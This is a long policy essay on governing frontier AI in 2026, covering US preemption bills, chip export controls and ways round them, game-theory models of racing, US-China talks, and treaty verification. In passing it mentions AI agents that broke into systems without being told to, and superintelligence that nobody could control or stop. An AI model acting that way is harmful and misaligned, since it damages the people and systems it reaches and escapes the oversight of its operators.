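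In 2025, Trump's allies in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a milder proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the draft as a plan to put existing federal programmes into law and to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws for three years.

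A draft bill that Transformer called the most serious AI safety bill yet would give CAISI $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. It would also make frontier developers hire auditors licensed by the agency to judge whether their precautions were adequate to prevent catastrophe. Under the draft, companies could ignore the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan said that the final bill would make it binding. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

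Supporters of the bargain argue that companies need one set of rules and that a federal agency can see classified evidence about foreign models. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, adds that the country urgently needs to start building federal institutions and waiting for a better bill would delay that. Opponents answer that states have produced all the binding American rules on frontier safety so far, and that a three-year ban on state laws is long for a field that changes as fast as AI. They also fear the ban would block some child-safety laws. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

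The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. A developer could satisfy all three state laws by reporting within New York's deadline, hiring the auditors Illinois requires and following California's rules on whistleblowers. The complaint is stronger against other state laws related to AI. States already had more than 131 AI-related laws by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). But many of those laws concern the use of AI, which the draft leaves to the states, so the draft would override state law where the patchwork burdens companies least. A national minimum, like the federal minimum wage, would start building the federal institutions while letting states set stricter rules, though companies would have less reason to support it.

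In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. After the Hugging Face incident, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, the bill was still before a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

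Eleven other AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 16 September, the House passed a bill about data centres' electricity costs, which fits the evidence that voters care more about household bills than about superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September. CNBC reported that, despite its name, the bill would pause advanced AI development until the federal government sets safety rules. Neither this bill nor the FRONTIER Act has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

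A new Congress may be more willing to act. In September, Trump's opposition made agreement difficult (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Even so, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a Senate bill, prompted largely by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) suggests that a federal standard could follow. Trump would still have to accept it unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

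### Chips, the strongest case of national power

Governments find it much easier to control chips than ideas. A rough formula shows why chips matter so much:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved)

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ per second but averages 40 per cent of that. The training would last about 96 days with 30,000 chips and more than two and a half years with 3,000, by which time the model would be far out of date.

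Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies essential machines. The process depends on American software and equipment at several stages, so the United States claims authority over many chips that never enter the country. Since October 2022 it has required licences to send the most advanced chips to China.

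Chinese developers found a legal way round this by renting chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, may now have to consider its Chinese customers as well as where the chips are.

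Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would be a large effect for one regulation, but Moonshot may keep some access if officials grant licences or fail to find every customer.

Smuggling is one way round the controls. A licence works only if the seller knows who will end up using the chips, and middlemen can hide that. Transformer reported in June that prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server company Supermicro for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China. It also said that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were reportedly seeking advanced chips through brokers and rental deals. The Commerce Department issued guidance that month clarifying that sales to Chinese firms' operations abroad also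 need licences. Congress was considering stricter controls in early December, according to The Washington Sun.

Another is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it or importing any chips. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though American developers' terms forbid using it to build competitors.

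People disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters in November that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation weakens chip controls but doesn't make them useless, because a company still needs chips to train the new model and serve its customers.

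US export controls on AI chips show that a national government can restrict access to computing power far beyond its borders. So far, the United States has used them to stay ahead of China, and they do not restrict the American companies whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026. They also depend on the president's priorities. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A leader who wanted to slow AI down could apply the same licensing system to very large chip purchases at home, but American companies would fall behind if China did not do something similar.

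### Where national power runs out

Governments have too few people who understand frontier models. Migineishvili and colleagues studied reports by 18 state AI committees and found that they emphasised benefits and usually discussed risks only briefly. Larger governments have tried to bring in experts. The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to help enforce the AI Act, and Britain has spent heavily on its AI Security Institute. The shortage is therefore partly a choice, although governments will always struggle to match the salaries that frontier developers pay.

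Officials learn much of what they know from the companies they supervise, and money does not solve that problem. Usually only the developer knows something as basic as the number of operations in a training run. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked just three models, made by xAI and OpenAI, above 10²⁶ operations, the main American threshold. Mythos, whose abilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among them, so either it fell below the threshold or outsiders could not tell that it was above it.

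Fixed thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth as many in a little over two years. A second Carnegie Endowment paper from 2025 therefore proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. The $500 million revenue test in California and New York partly does this, but a laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would escape the main duties. Officials can also find out what companies know through protected whistleblowers and the Commission's right to demand documents.

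Openly released models are harder to regulate because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither a fine nor an order to halt can recall the copies. Governments have mostly accepted this. The AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, though not those in its most dangerous class, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encourages open models. Chinese developers publish many of the best open models. Transformer reports an evaluation that placed DeepSeek's v4 Pro about three to six months behind the Western frontier in general ability and cybersecurity risk. If its successors stay that close, national limits on a dangerous ability may delay the spread of that ability by only months.

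A government can use those months to strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker has. For example, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind urged Congress in June to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, which would make it harder to turn an AI system's advice into a biological weapon. Screening would do little against an AI system that nobody could control, so the decision whether to publish such a system's weights matters much more.

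A government can influence foreign developers only if they want something from it. The EU can regulate American companies because they want European customers, and the United States can pressure Chinese companies because they want American chips. The more China replaces those chips, the less the United States will be able to do alone.

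## Formal models and the record of agreement between rival states

A president who slowed American AI developers would have no authority over Chinese ones. Opponents of slowing down often conclude that a nation that holds back only gives the lead to another, which may care even less about safety. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the race is, how much each side would gain by winning it, and whether either side could tell if the other was cheating.

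### Why a close race is more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and assumed that:

- each team has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ;
- each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution);
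- precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins;
- the winner's system avoids disaster with probability *s*;
- a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The number *e* stands for enmity. If it is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

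Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount of skill Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it roughly that probability of getting 1. If it stays behind, it has a probability *s* of getting 1 − *e*. The leader can increase its precautions only until these options are equally good for the runner-up, when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so

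*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

A leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. More competitors make a close race more likely, because the gap between the best two of *n* teams averages μ/(*n* + 1).

More information can also increase the danger. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), again up to 1, which is safer on average. A runner-up who knows the gap knows exactly how much safety to sacrifice in order to win, whereas one who doesn't know might sacrifice it for nothing. When μ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

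| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, nobody knows anyone's skill | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1, everyone knows everyone's skill | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, nobody knows anyone's skill | 0% | 60% |
| *e* = 0.5, everyone knows everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the danger in every case. So does a larger μ, because skill then matters more than willingness to take risks.

The model is simpler than any real race. Its teams cannot make agreements, drop out or learn from a near miss, and only one can win. The result about information is a weak argument for secrecy because it concerns what rivals know about each other's skill, whereas an agreement requires them to know whether the other side is keeping its promises.

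### From temptation to trust

A smaller model shows when agreement is possible. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. Mutual restraint is worth 60 points to each. A state that races alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 20, and if both race, each gets 50. Any racing, by one state or both, also brings a probability *p* of a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both, so the payoffs from any race have to be multiplied by 1 − *p*. The first figure in each cell is state A's payoff:

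| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 20(1 − *p*), 100(1 − *p*) |
| A races | 100(1 − *p*), 20(1 − *p*) | 50(1 − *p*), 50(1 − *p*) |

If B races, A gets 50(1 − *p*) by racing and only 20(1 − *p*) by holding back, so A should race unless catastrophe is certain. If B holds back, A gets 100(1 − *p*) by racing and 60 by holding back, so racing is better only if *p* is below 0.4.

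If the risk is below 0.4, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.4, each state does best by doing what the other does, whether that is racing or restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Leaders who come to believe that the risk is above 0.4 no longer want to cheat, as long as they expect the other side to show restraint.

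The higher the risk, *p*, the less the states need to trust each other. State A should show restraint if it thinks the probability that State B will do the same is higher than 30(1 − *p*)/(70*p* − 10). This threshold is 77 per cent if *p* is 0.45, 60 per cent if it is 0.5 and 23 per cent if it is 0.7. What leaders say in public can therefore affect what their rivals do. A Chinese leader who put the risk at 50 per cent would need to think the chance of American restraint was above 60 per cent, and would find that harder to believe after hearing President Trump say that extinction does not concern him.

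Few experts put the risk anywhere near 40 per cent, but the threshold depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 66 points instead of 100, the threshold would be about 9 per cent. If racing alone were still worth 100 but a catastrophe were worth −900 instead of 0, because extinction is far worse than losing a race, the threshold would be 4 per cent. Two leaders who agree about the risk may therefore choose differently if one expects to gain much more from winning.

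Below the threshold, a state loses by restraining itself alone, as opponents of slowing down say. But both states are better off with mutual restraint even if *p* is 0, so this is not an objection to an agreement. The agreement would need an expected penalty for cheating of more than 40 − 100*p* points. If the risk were 10 per cent, the expected penalty would have to exceed 30 points. If inspectors caught three-quarters of cheats, the penalty for those caught would then have to exceed 40 points.

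The example also assumes that one state racing is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that the risk is 30 per cent if one state races and 80 per cent if both do. A state whose rival races would then get 14 points by holding back and 10 by racing too, so it would do better to hold back, even though this gives its rival the lead.

More elaborate models give similar results. RAND has described the competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as a possible prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds existential risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. These results show what rational leaders would do if they agreed about the danger, but are not evidence that real leaders agree.

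### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

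The Chinese government confirmed the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement with little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported. If an AI agent broke into a foreign hospital without anyone telling it to, that might count as an incident but not as misuse.

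Trump and Xi also gave different impressions of what China wanted. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Later that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. Neither government seemed to trust the other's motives much. Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, Asia Times (2026) reported, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

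The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter chip controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC they both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" meant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported the same day that Trump had opposed global regulation, while Xi had urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

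The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the most specific commitment from Shenzhen. He said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he spoke only of "major" military actions. The difference matters for an air-defence system that picks targets in seconds, because firing at one drone is a military decision but hardly a major action. "Involved" could mean approving each shot or switching the system on in the morning. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should control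 any decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these agreements limits how either country develops AI. In the two-state example, they would not stop either state from racing, but they might make each more willing to trust the other. The incident channel could be especially useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and officials in Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government also cannot warn another about an incident that its own companies have not noticed or disclosed, and OpenAI was slow both to notice the Medicare breach and to disclose it.

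### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without

Rival states have made much stricter agreements about other dangerous technologies. The most useful comparison is between two Cold War treaties that ban or limit whole classes of weapons.

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1975 |
| Who must do without the weapons | All members except five recognised nuclear states | All members |
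| How members check on one another | International inspectors measure nuclear material | No inspectors, though members can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Main failures | Iraq hid a weapons programme, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries felt safe under American protection or never wanted a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built bombs. But the treaty's inspections made secret programmes riskier. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb while they were visiting the sites it had declared. Governments responded by giving the International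 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, wider powers to look for undeclared activity in countries that agreed to this.

The history of biological weapons supports some of the fears of those who oppose unilateral restraint. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union later joined the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

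Nixon's restraint gave the lead in biological weapons to the Soviet Union, which cheated. The lead gained the Soviets very little, because the United States still had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to use in battle without endangering one's own side. A country can tolerate losing a race if it can still defend itself. People who want to race for superintelligence believe the loser could not defend itself, and neither treaty is evidence about whether they are right.

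The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the countries that were ahead stay ahead. A freeze on AI would likewise keep the United States ahead. China would have less reason to sign unless it feared the technology more than it minded being in second place, or received something in return, such as chips.

### What AI inspectors would have to measure

States can verify compliance with agreements on nuclear weapons more easily than with agreements on AI, partly because nuclear weapons need rare materials that instruments can detect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, but nobody can state a similar threshold for AI. Advanced chips resemble uranium in one respect, because few factories can make them, but the same chips also run customer service programs, and the knowledge needed to use them spreads as easily as knowledge of microbiology.

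Inspectors of a serious AI agreement would have to find out at least four things:

1. Where the advanced chips are.
2. Whether the chips are training new models, running research experiments or serving customers.
3. How capable and controllable the resulting models are, including those that companies use only internally.
4. How far researchers have reduced the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model.

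Factory records and sales documents would help with the first. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 30,000 of them use as much electricity as about 35,000 American homes. But a government could spread the chips over many buildings or put them next to a factory that already uses a lot of power.

For the second, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the work to see whether the records matched. They could check a random sample of the chips. If a developer cheated on 1,000 of a million declared chips, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one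 of them. The check would not cover undeclared chips, just as inspections in Iraq had missed undeclared sites.

Better access would only partly help with the third. Inspectors can confirm that a developer ran a safety test, but without a reliable measure of alignment they could not certify that a model that passed was safe. An agreement would probably have to limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and training operations, even though these are imperfect measures of danger.

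The fourth matters because fixed limits become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability kept halving every eight months for five years, a model that now takes 30,000 chips would take fewer than 200, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

Inspections can create new dangers. Each side would worry that the other's inspectors might steal an AI model's weights. Inspectors might also discover that a rival was only weeks behind, and in the formal model by Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge would make the leader cut its precautions. Equipment that reported only whether a developer had followed the rules would reduce both problems, but both governments would have to trust whoever built it.

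### Five strategies for a country with a rival

Staying ahead is the closest of the five to current American policy. Bessent called the lead of American companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The race model gives this some support, because a team with a long lead can take more precautions, but the leader has to be willing to use the lead that way. The Manhattan Project carried on after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany, the rival that had prompted many scientists to join, was nowhere near an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. Even a patient leader might not have enough time if Lifland is right that making advanced AI safe would take far longer than the American lead.

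RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticises the strategy on different grounds, arguing that countries are in a long competition to put AI to use throughout their economies rather than a sprint to invent AGI. If so, being first by a few months would be worth far less than 100 points, and a state would have less reason to cut safety work to be first. Cooperation would also be easier, because a state that cheated one year could expect its rival to retaliate the next.

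*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains that under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Those rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres.

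The threat of sabotage could deter even leaders who think AI is safe. In the two-state example, suppose sabotage would leave a lone racer with 40 points instead of 100. Even if *p* were 0, a state whose rival was restraining itself should also show restraint once the chance of sabotage passed two-thirds.

MAIM's weakness is that a state has to attack before it can be sure what its rival is doing. A data centre about to produce superintelligence may look from outside like one serving customers, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. If a state waited for proof, it could be too late to stop its rival, but attacking on a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. A computer worm that experts attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching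 more uranium than before. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

RAND advises spending money now to keep options open, a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action", which puts off choosing a policy. According to Clark, the possible policies include dominating the field, developing superintelligence jointly with China, stopping everyone at a fixed level of capability, and building self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. The right choice depends on questions nobody can answer yet, such as how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, and whether states can restrain one another.

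Preparing under such uncertainty is sensible, but the government will lose some options while it waits. An agreement to count chips is easiest to check before states build secret stocks of them, and before a dangerous model needs only a few hundred chips. A rival may also struggle to distinguish American preparations from racing, particularly since the strategy aims to secure American advantage as well as human survival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related proposal, which concentrates on avoiding strategic disaster without trying to win the race or slow it. That would be wise if the main danger were war or attacks with AI-enabled weapons, but resilience is little help against a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

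The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree to slow the development of superintelligence. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a detailed scenario in which decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries continue towards superintelligence slowly. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal that would let the United States and China take time over safety without either worrying that the other was cutting corners.

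The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says that the two governments would track 98.5 per cent of chips, using verification technology that would take one or two years to develop. They would allow rapid progress in the early 2030s, then pause for alignment research when models were about as capable as human geniuses. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the untracked 1.5 per cent would amount to 300,000. At the speeds assumed earlier, those could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. They would still be few compared with the tracked chips, so a cheat would probably start well behind. The danger would grow during the pause, because a cheat could catch up while everyone else had stopped development.

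Even Plan A's slowdown would be fast by ordinary standards. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The people who ran the deal would also have great power over everyone else, because they would decide how capable AI could become.

But the greatest difficulty is that both governments would have to keep the deal for more than a decade, through at least three American presidential elections. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying with it. If either side abandoned Plan A during the pause, the race would resume from a far more dangerous position than today's, because models as capable as human geniuses would already be available to do the research.

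A treaty against superintelligence would be meant to avoid that position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until people could develop superintelligence safely. Meanwhile, people could keep using current AI. The treaty has an advantage over Plan A, because a state that left early would start from weaker models.

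Limits on training alone would weaken as researchers learned to do more with fewer chips, so the proposal also restricts research. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't see every idea in a mathematician's notebook or every experiment a small team runs on a few machines. This part of the treaty would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union hid thousands of scientists for well over a decade. It would have to rely on some of the same remedies, such as defectors, whistleblowers and spies.
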